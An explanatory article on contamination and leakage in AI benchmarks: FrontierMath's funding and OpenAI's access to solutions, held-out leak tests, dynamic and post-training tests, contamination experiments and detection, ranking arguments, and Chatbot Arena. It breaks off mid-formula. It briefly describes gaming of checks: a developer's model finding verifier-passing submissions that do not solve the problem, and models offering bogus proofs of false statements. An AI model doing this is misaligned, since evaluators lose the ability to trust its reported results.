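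Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes how the test is run and graded. A model may reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens, and then submits a short program that outputs its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns none.

Grading is easy because nobody has to read a proof, but this also means a model can get credit without proving its answer. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, combinatorics researcher Jay Pantone found that models had solved two of his problems with valid numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

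The grading also makes secrecy more important, because a model that has seen a FrontierMath answer may only need to reproduce a number, rather than working code as in SWE-bench. Epoch AI has therefore published only 12 problems as samples and calculates its scores from the rest.

### Who paid, and who knew

These problems are expensive. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark. OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would test, agreed to pay. It commissioned and owns the 300 problems of Tiers 1–3, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains.

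Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November 2024 announcement, but received it only in time for OpenAI's presentation of a new model, o3, on 20 December. OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

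Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying them. According to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. The contract doesn't fully excuse this, because Epoch AI acknowledges that it could have told contributors an AI company was the sponsor but did not do so consistently.

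In January 2025 a public dispute broke out over the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Critics replied that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept such a promise. They also pointed out that a company can tune its models to a test without training on it, by keeping whichever training method scores best. Only OpenAI could do this using the answers, so the arrangement could bias comparisons with its competitors. Some contributors might also have refused to help an AI company improve its models.

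Epoch AI conceded the point about openness. Besiroglu said it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors, and Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on held-out problems. OpenAI's side denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing partly supports this, since OpenAI announced o3 only six weeks after Epoch AI announced the benchmark, although OpenAI may have received some problems earlier.

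### What OpenAI could see

In December 2024 OpenAI could see the statement (the question) and the solution of every FrontierMath problem it had commissioned so far. Glazer said that Epoch AI was still developing the held-out set, and the clarification said that it was "finalizing" 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements without the solutions. Besiroglu's first account had suggested that there were already problems OpenAI could not fully see, because he described the held-out set as a separate set that Epoch AI kept private.

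So the held-out set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced the 25.2%. Epoch AI probably finished it around 28 February 2025, the date in the name of the version with all 300 problems. Epoch AI's conflict-of-interest statement links the 50 withheld solutions to a version it dates only as "XX-XX-25".

OpenAI later paid for Tier 4 as well, on stricter terms. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* specifies what access OpenAI had to both private sets before the benchmark's 2026 revision.

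| Private set | Problems | Statements OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI could see | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

Tier 4 is much better protected. OpenAI had every Tier 1–3 problem statement and could have paid mathematicians for the missing solutions, but under the agreement it did not receive even the statements of 20 Tier 4 problems. OpenAI could still see those problems when Epoch AI tested OpenAI's models on them, unless Epoch AI hid them by some technical means.

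### Two scores for o3

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports that Epoch AI published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%, less than half of OpenAI's figure. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI suggested that the gap may have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, allowed the model more computing, or tested it on different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI may have used the 180 problems of the November 2024 version, whereas Epoch AI used the 290 private problems of the February 2025 version.

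That difference probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If nearly all of those problems remained in the larger set and o3 failed every new one, it would still score about 15%.

The computing budget is a more convincing explanation. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold, to a million, because models kept running out. The limit for o3 had therefore been about 100,000 tokens. The model could also have changed between December and its release in April.

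A smaller model, o3-mini, shows a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of over 32% with the 11% that Epoch AI measured. OpenAI also reported over 28% on Tier 3, the hardest problems, which is almost as high as its score on the whole set. Epoch AI found a much steeper drop after Tier 1, though it ran o3-mini at a lower setting for that comparison.

The low scores in Epoch AI's test are fairly good evidence that OpenAI had not trained the released models on the solutions. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in that test, because reciting a number takes few tokens. This weakens the case for treating the flat result as a sign of memorised answers, which critics could do because memory doesn't depend on difficulty. The low scores are weaker evidence against the subtler practice of choosing training methods by their FrontierMath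 scores.

### Testing for a leak with held-out problems

A held-out set allows a more direct test. If a developer's access to the solutions has raised its model's score, the model should do better on the problems with known solutions than on the others. Suppose a model solves 150 of 250 seen problems (60%) and 25 of 50 unseen ones (50%). The gap is 10 points, and its standard error is

SE = √(0.60 × 0.40/250 + 0.50 × 0.50/50) = √(0.00096 + 0.00500) ≈ 0.077,

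or 7.7 points. The 95% interval extends about 15 points to each side, from −5 to +25. Zero lies well inside it, so the gap does not exceed chance. Even if access made no difference, a gap of at least 10 points in one direction or the other would occur about one time in five.

That result wouldn't clear the developer, because an interval of −5 to +25 points is compatible with both no leak and a very large one. The interval is wide mainly because the unseen set is small. That set contributes 0.00500 of the 0.00596 under the square root, so adding thousands of seen problems would barely narrow the interval. With the seen score at 60%, the gap would exceed chance only if the model solved 22 or fewer of the 50 unseen problems. To detect a gap of 10 points, the tester would need about 150 unseen problems.

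The two sets must also be equally hard for the comparison to be fair. Epoch AI chose the 50 withheld solutions at random, so this comparison is fairer than the one between SWE-bench Pro's public and commercial splits.

GPT-5.4 Pro's results on Tiers 1–3 were very close to the invented example. It solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, and the 95% interval for the difference is again about −5 to +25 points.

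On Tier 4, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI didn't have, solving 55% of them (11 of 20) compared with 25% of those OpenAI had (7 of 28). Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. The Tier 4 difference would be barely significant by the simple formula, but that formula is unreliable for samples this small. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to them, gives a probability of about 7% for a result at least this unusual if there were no real difference.

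An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 5 of the 28 seen problems and 10 of the 20 unseen ones. Epoch AI summed this up as "no evidence of over-fitting", which is correct but does not rule over-fitting out. The unseen problems are probably easier, so access to the solutions could have raised the score on the seen problems considerably and still left it lower than the score on the unseen ones.

Testers could allow for this by running another company's model on the same two sets. Anthropic and Google had no access to the solutions, so any gap between one of their models' scores on the two sets should reflect difficulty and chance. If OpenAI's models did noticeably better on the seen problems than expected from that gap, OpenAI's access would be a likely reason.

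### Errors in 42% of the problems

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

The final count was higher still, at 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed the other 12 in a second version, released on 12 June 2026. In Tier 4, it removed 7 problems and kept 43, 12 of which had needed correction.

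According to 量子位, OpenAI noticed during its own testing that FrontierMath contained more errors than expected. Epoch AI then began an independent audit, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspicious problems and mathematicians reviewed them one by one.

Scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the corrected version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record on the old version with 50% and 38%. Because these are different models, the increase reflects both corrected problems and real progress, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

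The errors also cast doubt on an earlier finding. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025, examined how many problems models could solve if they had many attempts. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other run had solved, and all the runs together had solved 57%. Much of this apparent limit on the models was probably due to faults in the benchmark, since 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 later needed correction or removal, which leaves 57% that did not. The two percentages match partly by coincidence, because models had surely failed some sound problems and passed some faulty ones.

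Secrecy may well have caused the delay, because outsiders couldn't check the problems and contributors had promised not to share them. If Epoch AI had published all 300, some mathematicians would have tried them for pleasure and complained about the flawed ones.

SWE-bench Verified suggests that publishing the problems would not have been enough. Anyone could inspect its items, yet OpenAI did not publish its audit of them until eighteen months after releasing the benchmark, about the same time as FrontierMath took to get from its announcement to the notice of May 2026. Even one of FrontierMath's published sample problems was misstated until January 2026. Several models had been correctly answering the problem as written, and the grader had marked them wrong.

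The weakness of early models probably mattered more. When the best model solves 2% of the problems, its disagreement with the answer key is no reason to doubt the key. Once several strong models agree on a different answer, a mathematician has good reason to spend a day checking it. Secrecy did limit who could make that comparison, since only Epoch AI and OpenAI had most of the solutions, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding errors that lowered its scores. An audit that starts from such disagreements can also miss a problem where the models give the same wrong answer as the key.

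### The end of Tier 4

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Across all earlier runs, models had solved only three of its problems, each time relying on assumptions they didn't fully justify. According to 量子位, Epoch AI had suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

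After the revision, Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. The 97.6% score means 40 of the 41 were solved. 量子位 credits Claude Fable 5 with 90.2%, while Epoch AI and OpenAI give it about 88%, a difference of one problem (37 solved or 36). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set an earlier record of 13%, beating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem.

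Even GPT-6 Astra's lead of four problems over Claude Fable 5 could be luck. Suppose it solved everything that Claude Fable 5 solved and four more. If each model was equally likely to be the only one to solve each of those four, the chance that the same model would solve all four is 1 in 8. OpenAI also ran the tests itself and published each model's best result across its effort settings, which tends to favour a model tested at more settings.

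In the same update, GPT-6 Astra solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, so models have now solved every problem in the tier at least once. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The last problem was another of Pantone's, and he said that this time the model's method was close to his own instead of a numerical shortcut.

Leaked solutions can't explain this result. OpenAI had no access to 20 of the old Tier 4 problems, and the revision removed only 7 problems from the tier. Unless Epoch AI changed the access terms during the revision, at least 13 held-out problems remained, and GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. Claude Fable 5 solved about 36 problems, although Anthropic had no access to any of the solutions. The funding arrangement may have shifted particular scores by a few points, but the models did learn to solve problems of this kind.

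### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI had already started FrontierMath: Open Problems, a test with no answers to leak because it consists of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch AI's post *FrontierMath* introduced a pilot of 14 problems in January 2026 and gives an example from number theory. The task is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as the group M23. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists, but no known method finds one. A computer can quickly check a candidate.

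Each problem has a program of this kind, called a verifier, instead of an answer key. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model must submit an algorithm, and the verifier tests it on large numbers for which no construction is known. Repeated attempts matter less here than in an ordinary test, because a solution found on the thousandth attempt is still new mathematics. It is still useful to know how much the attempts cost.

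By the end of July 2026 the benchmark had grown to 50 problems and AI had solved three, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The drawback is that each problem can be used only once. After its solution is published, later models can look it up, so Epoch AI retires the problem. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI therefore doesn't give models percentage scores. Suppose one model solves 5 of 50 problems and a later model solves none of the remaining 45. The later model may still be better, because the first model had already solved the easiest problems.

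Replacing the problems is expensive, since mathematicians have to find suitable ones and programmers have to build the verifiers. Epoch AI covers part of the cost by selling access to the verifiers. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. The terms are better than those for the original benchmark, because Epoch AI owns the problems and any company can buy the same access. The buyer also gets only a program that checks answers, so it has no answers to memorise. But a verifier can have faults, and a developer with unlimited use of one might find a submission that passes without solving the intended problem. Epoch AI has promised to report such cases.

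Failures on this benchmark are hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution its verifiers could accept, because the object the problem asks for doesn't exist or is too large to check. The need for a verifier also excludes much of mathematics, including work that mainly produces new theory.

A second set of open problems handles solved problems differently. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most significant and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. The problems are public and stay in the set after someone solves them. When comparing later models, Epoch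 AI plans to leave out any problem solved before those models' training data ends. This also shrinks the set over time, but it still gives a score that applies to several models.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom argue that announcements of AI solutions can't replace a systematic study, because companies seldom reveal how many problems they tried. In the first test, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and more attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard test.

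These figures probably understate what the model can do in ordinary mathematical writing. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

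## Tests written after a model was trained

A model can't have trained on questions written after its training ended. This protection is cheaper than secrecy and doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. Test makers can collect new questions that people wrote for some other purpose, commission a close imitation of an old test, or have a program generate variants of old questions.

### Collecting dated questions

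LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from three contest sites and records the date of each contest. Testers score a model only on problems from contests held after its training data ends. LiveBench also draws on recent sources, with automatically graded questions in mathematics, reasoning, coding, language and other subjects. Its subtitle originally described the benchmark as "contamination-free" but now says "contamination-limited", which is more accurate.

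MathArena, a project run mainly from ETH Zurich, began with mathematics contests for students. Contest organisers need hard, original problems every year anyway, so the testers get them for free. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, usually within days of each contest. The model fees were about $2,000.

Balunovic and colleagues also looked for contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American exam that helps select students for the national olympiad. Its problems had been online for a year. A model that does better on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 may have memorised answers, or the 2024 exam may have been easier. To account for differences in difficulty, they used students' results, assuming that a model that matches the top 1% of students one year should match them the next. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher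 on the 2024 exam than expected from this comparison, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest.

A recent date doesn't guarantee that a question is new. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found 8 of AIME's 30 and 1 of HMMT's 30 in similar form. Most were easy problems that made little difference to the results. Chance also has a large effect on results from small contests. GPT-5 had the best average over four contests, but the 95% interval for its rank ran from first to fourth.

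### GSM1k, a twin of an old test

Researchers can use student results to correct for a harder year only if students sit the exam. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, instead tried to write new questions exactly as hard as the old ones. They modelled their test, GSM1k, on GSM8K, the school mathematics set public since 2021.

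Human writers each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. Large numbers are harder for models, so the team dropped more problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,250.

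The team then checked that the two sets matched. Nineteen workers tried to spot the one new problem among four old ones. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, which is not significantly different from the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, with 15 minutes for each set. GSM1k may therefore be slightly easier, in which case it slightly understates how much models had overfitted to GSM8K.

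In the first version of the study, from May 2024, accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems, and nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. In a revised version, which used 1,205 problems and allowed longer answers, the largest drop was 8%. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from the test set-up. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 13% figure.

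The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that more careful filtering of training data is the main reason, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for just one of its models. They think a strong enough model learns the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the questions. Even the overfitted models had learned much of it. Phi-3's score fell by almost 10%, but it still solved over 68% of the new problems.

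Writing a twin of an existing test takes months of paid work, and the twin becomes less reliable over time, like any other test. Scale AI kept GSM1k private, except that it sent the questions to the companies whose models it tested. It promised to publish the set by the end of 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models scored 95%.

### Filling in a template

In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A template replaces the 3 and each 2 with blanks, and a program fills them with new numbers for every test and never reuses those numbers. The variants take almost no work to produce, and having memorised "624" doesn't help a model solve them.

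A model that has memorised the method still passes a test that only changes the numbers in known problems. Balunovic and colleagues object to such tests because every variant calls for the same chain of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues add that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. New numbers can also change the difficulty without anyone noticing, because a problem about writing 47 pages to 386 friends requires harder arithmetic than one about writing 3 pages to 2 friends.

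### Which dynamic benchmarks are still running

LiveCodeBench is no longer kept up to date. As of July 2026, its newest release ended with problems from April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*. Developers have almost certainly trained the latest models on data from after that date, so the date filter leaves no problems to test them on. According to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*, the testing company has archived the benchmark as saturated, with Claude Fable 5.1 first at 90.5% and the next two models within about a point.

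LiveBench's freshness is harder to judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* describes a complete refresh every six months, with a delay before the newest questions become public. But SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench*, a summary of the project's code repository from early 2026, dates the newest public questions to November 2024. Programmers were still updating the code, and newer private questions may exist, but anyone running the public version is using an old, fixed test.

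MathArena is still active, but it has had to change its source. Models saturated the student contests, so the project now builds questions from new research papers on the preprint site arXiv. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe three sets:

- ArXivMath asks for a final answer that a recent paper established. In August 2026, 25 of its 57 questions came from papers that settled an open problem.
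- BrokenArXiv asks the model to try to prove a statement that a recent paper refuted. The model gets three points for recognising that the statement is false, two for admitting that it can't prove it, one for quietly proving something else and none for a bogus proof.
- ArXivLean asks for a proof of a new result in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs.

An AI model screens papers and drafts the questions, and a person reviews them. The tested models can run code but have no internet access, so they can't look up the papers. The team makes new ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv questions every month and retires each ArXivMath edition after three months.

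| Model | ArXivMath, Aug. | ArXivMath, Sept. | ArXivMath, Oct. | BrokenArXiv, Oct. | ArXivLean, Sept. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% | 49.7% | not tested |

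These scores are very high, and the questions are mostly newer than the models' training data, so memorised test answers can't explain the recent progress in mathematics. But on BrokenArXiv, three of the five models scored below the 66.7% that a model would get by always replying "I can't prove this".

The table also shows why it is hard to track progress with a test whose questions change. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by 18.5 points between September and October, although the model was the same. The October questions may have been harder for it, or the drop may have been chance. Each edition has only about 50 questions, so the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 19 points, using the simple formula for independent samples.

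To compare models across editions, Dekoninck and colleagues use all the results they have to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then predict how a model would do on questions it never attempted. They estimate that o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, would score 17.6% on the current questions, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These estimates depend on enough models having answered both old and new questions.

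The project can also favour a model by accident. GPT-6.1 Sol drafted the BrokenArXiv questions for September and October, and it came first on both editions. Dekoninck and colleagues answer the general worry about AI-written questions by comparing ArXivMath with FrontierMath Tier 4, whose questions people wrote. Across 28 models, scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.95. This supports the broad ranking of models, but when models range from weak to very strong, a correlation can be that high even if one developer's models get a few extra points.

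Money is a more immediate problem. Drafting one ArXivMath edition takes about $100 in model fees and a day of a reviewer's time. Running the models costs more (over $11 per problem for Gemini 4 Argon). MathArena skipped its July 2026 edition because it couldn't afford to create and run it.

### Contamination in measured doses

None of these comparisons shows directly how much exposure to test items raises a score. Some researchers have therefore contaminated models on purpose.

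In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. The models' scores hardly improved with up to about 10 copies, but jumped almost to the maximum at about 100.

These models had learned only to recite. When the team changed only the wording of the problems, or only the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero at every reported level of contamination. Even on the original problems, raising the sampling temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are) from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions were also harder to recite than short ones.

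Those doses were a far larger share of the training data than an accidental leak would be at a leading developer. The largest model had 344 million parameters and was trained on about 7 billion tokens. A hundred copies of the test set come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of that total, whereas leading developers train on trillions of tokens. The models were also too small to solve competition problems except from memory, so the experiment can't show how a partial hint would affect a capable model.

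In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) contaminated models that had already been pretrained. He wrote 2,048 families of small programming tasks, each with four plausible values to choose from. The right value was arbitrary, so a model could not work it out through skill. For each type of task, Singh trained two versions of each model. Version A saw the answers to half of the families, each in two formats repeated 32 times, and version B saw the answers to the other half. Every task therefore served as its own control, which cancelled out differences in difficulty.

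Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four values. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Unlike in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain remained when Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points). When Singh also changed the structure around the task, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points.

The two results are compatible. Singh's models, with 7 and 31 billion parameters, already understood language well when he contaminated them, so they could probably recognise a familiar task in new words. Schaeffer's tiny models could only continue a familiar string. Modern commercial models are much more like Singh's, so paraphrasing a leaked benchmark is unlikely to fix it.

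But subtracting Singh's figures from published scores would not correct them. He chose how strongly the added training influenced each model, and a different setting would have given a different gain. Solving his tasks also depends entirely on knowing a leaked fact, whereas a model can often solve a real test item without leaked information. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with copies of items from MuSR, a real benchmark, the gain was about 20 points.

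### Looking for contamination from outside

If testers could detect which benchmarks a model had trained on, they could ignore its scores on those. The best detection methods now work well for open models with known training data. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) cut off a benchmark text at chosen points and ask the model for the next token, first with only the preceding text and then with extracts from similar items in the same benchmark placed before it. The extracts help the model predict a text that is new to it, because they reveal the style and subject. They help less when the model has memorised the text, and often make its predictions worse, because they disrupt its recall.

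Given one dataset that a model trained on and one that it didn't, this method ranks the pair correctly about 95% of the time. For single documents the figure is only about 74%, so the method provides little evidence of whether a model has seen a particular item.

The method did much worse on commercial models. It works only if the model continues a text, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant would, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi and two DeepSeek models, the method gave old public datasets about the same scores as control datasets from 2026.

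A clean verdict does little to show that a model has not seen a test. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, has been on the web since 2020, and any large collection of web text very probably contains it. Yet on all five commercial models, its contamination score was no higher than those of the new datasets. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict most of this familiar text correctly, so the extracts can change little.

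Suppose a detector catches 20% of contaminated benchmarks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A tester who thought a benchmark had a 50% chance of being contaminated should lower that only to about 46% if the detector finds no evidence of contamination.

Lau and colleagues accept that a positive result can't prove a developer trained on particular data, because old and new texts also differ in style and subject. Singh points out that even proof of exposure wouldn't show how much that exposure raised the score.

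### Rankings that outlast scores

Testers may not need to know the size of the error. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces the computer scientist Moritz Hardt as the author of a new book on benchmarks. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they are broken but fixable. He has also studied why they drove progress anyway, and a large part of his answer is that they are much better at ranking models than at measuring them.

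His main evidence comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been tuning systems to the same ImageNet test photographs for years. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, an approach that later inspired GSM1k. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. But the ranking of the systems barely changed, and gains on the old photographs carried over to the new ones, so anyone who had used ImageNet to choose the better of two systems had usually chosen correctly.

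The reason is simple arithmetic. If a model's score S is its true ability A plus an error B, the gap between two models is

S₁ − S₂ = (A₁ − A₂) + (B₁ − B₂).

An error that affects two models equally doesn't change the difference between their scores. A set of slightly harder photographs lowers every model's score by a similar amount, and so does a faulty answer key. This is probably why correcting 42% of FrontierMath's problems raised scores without much changing the ranking. Similarly, on MathArena's ArXivMath, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell 18.5 points between the September and October editions, but the order of the five models stayed the same.

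However, the ImageNet competitors all trained on the same images, whereas language models are trained on different data, which makes unequal errors much more likely. On AIME 2024, the apparent inflation ranged from almost nothing to about 40 points, enough to put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. In a milder example from the original GSM1k study, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-34B-Chat and Xwin-Math-13B scored within one point of each other on GSM8K, at 63% to 64%. They differed clearly on the new problems, scoring 59.4%, 56.9% and 52.9%.

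Errors can differ between models even if no developer has trained on any test item. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner use "training on the test task" to mean training a model on the kind of problem a benchmark contains. They don't regard it as cheating, but it makes models harder to compare, because one developer may have done far more of it than another. Dekoninck and colleagues have shown how easy this training is to do. They ran their question-making process on old papers, produced almost 6,000 questions and trained a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv.

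Hardt and his colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same set of relevant examples before comparing them, so that all have had the same practice for the test. When they did this with open models on MMLU and GSM8K, newer models lost most of their advantage over older ones trained with similar computing power. Much of the apparent progress in those models had come from better preparation for the test.

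This procedure shows which model has more potential once both have prepared equally, which is useful to a researcher choosing a model to build on. But a customer who will use a model as sold has good reason to care about the practice it has already had. The procedure also requires access to a model's weights, or at least a fine-tuning service, and outsiders have neither for many leading commercial models.

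It is also unclear whether equal practice would remove an advantage from memorised answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on MATH's separate practice problems made lightly contaminated models better at predicting the test solutions and heavily contaminated ones worse, apparently because the latter forgot what they had memorised. This suggests that equal practice can remove some of the advantage, at least in very small models.

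Rankings are also unreliable when models' scores are close. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Gemini 4 Argon on ArXivMath in August and lost to it in September and October, by margins that chance could easily produce. On SWE-bench Pro, two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places between the public and commercial splits. A ranking on one test also may not hold for a different ability. Gemini 4 Argon was second of the five models on ArXivMath in October but last on BrokenArXiv.

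Even a perfect ranking of models would not help with some decisions. A hospital needs to know how often a model gets a dose wrong, and a safety tester needs to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The top-ranked model may not be accurate enough for the hospital, and even the lowest-ranked one may already be too dangerous for the tester. Hardt's argument supports using old, leaky benchmarks to choose between models that differ clearly and have had similar training, but it does not support treating a score such as 82% as a measure of what a model can do.

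### Publishing questions that models can't learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose preventing contamination by publishing benchmarks in a form that lets a model answer the questions but not train on them.

The idea relies on how transformers, the usual design for language models, process text. As a model reads a question, it computes a large set of numbers for each token and stores some of them in a "key–value cache", so that it doesn't have to reread the question while it writes. The model can answer using only this cache and one further internal state, but it can't learn from the question without the original text, because training consists of predicting each token from the ones before it. Test makers would therefore run each question through an "anchor" model and publish the resulting numbers instead of the words. They could publish the answers as ordinary text, since a model learns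 little from an answer without its question.

Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that attackers have already reconstructed text from such caches. They reply that these attacks work much less well on newer model designs, and that test makers could add noise or keep the anchor model's weights secret. A more basic attack looks hard to prevent, because if a model can read the cache well enough to answer the question, someone can ask it to repeat the question.

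Also, only the anchor model can use the numbers directly, so testers would have to translate them for every other model. Experiments that join parts of different networks suggest that translation can work, but errors could build up over a long answer, and a low score might reflect a bad translation. Translation uses the weights of both models, so the developer of a closed model would have to do it, and outsiders would again have to trust the developer.

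Storage is a smaller obstacle. For one older model, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, which compression can reduce to about 350 megabytes. The scheme is also poorly suited to tasks in which the model's actions change the situation, and developers increasingly report results on such tasks.

The loss of readability may be the most serious drawback of encoding a test. Experts found the unfair tests in SWE-bench and the wrong answers in FrontierMath by reading the items. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking that models score the same on the encoded version as on the original text, but this would only confirm that the encoding had preserved the questions, including any mistakes.

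## Chatbot Arena: ranking by users' votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a free website, ask whatever they like, compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site has no set questions or answer key. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. By June 2026 visitors had cast more than 10 million votes, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

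### From votes to ratings

The site picks two models and labels them "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence it. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get so many different people to follow one scoring scheme.

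A plain win percentage would flatter a model that had faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sports. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, the formula is

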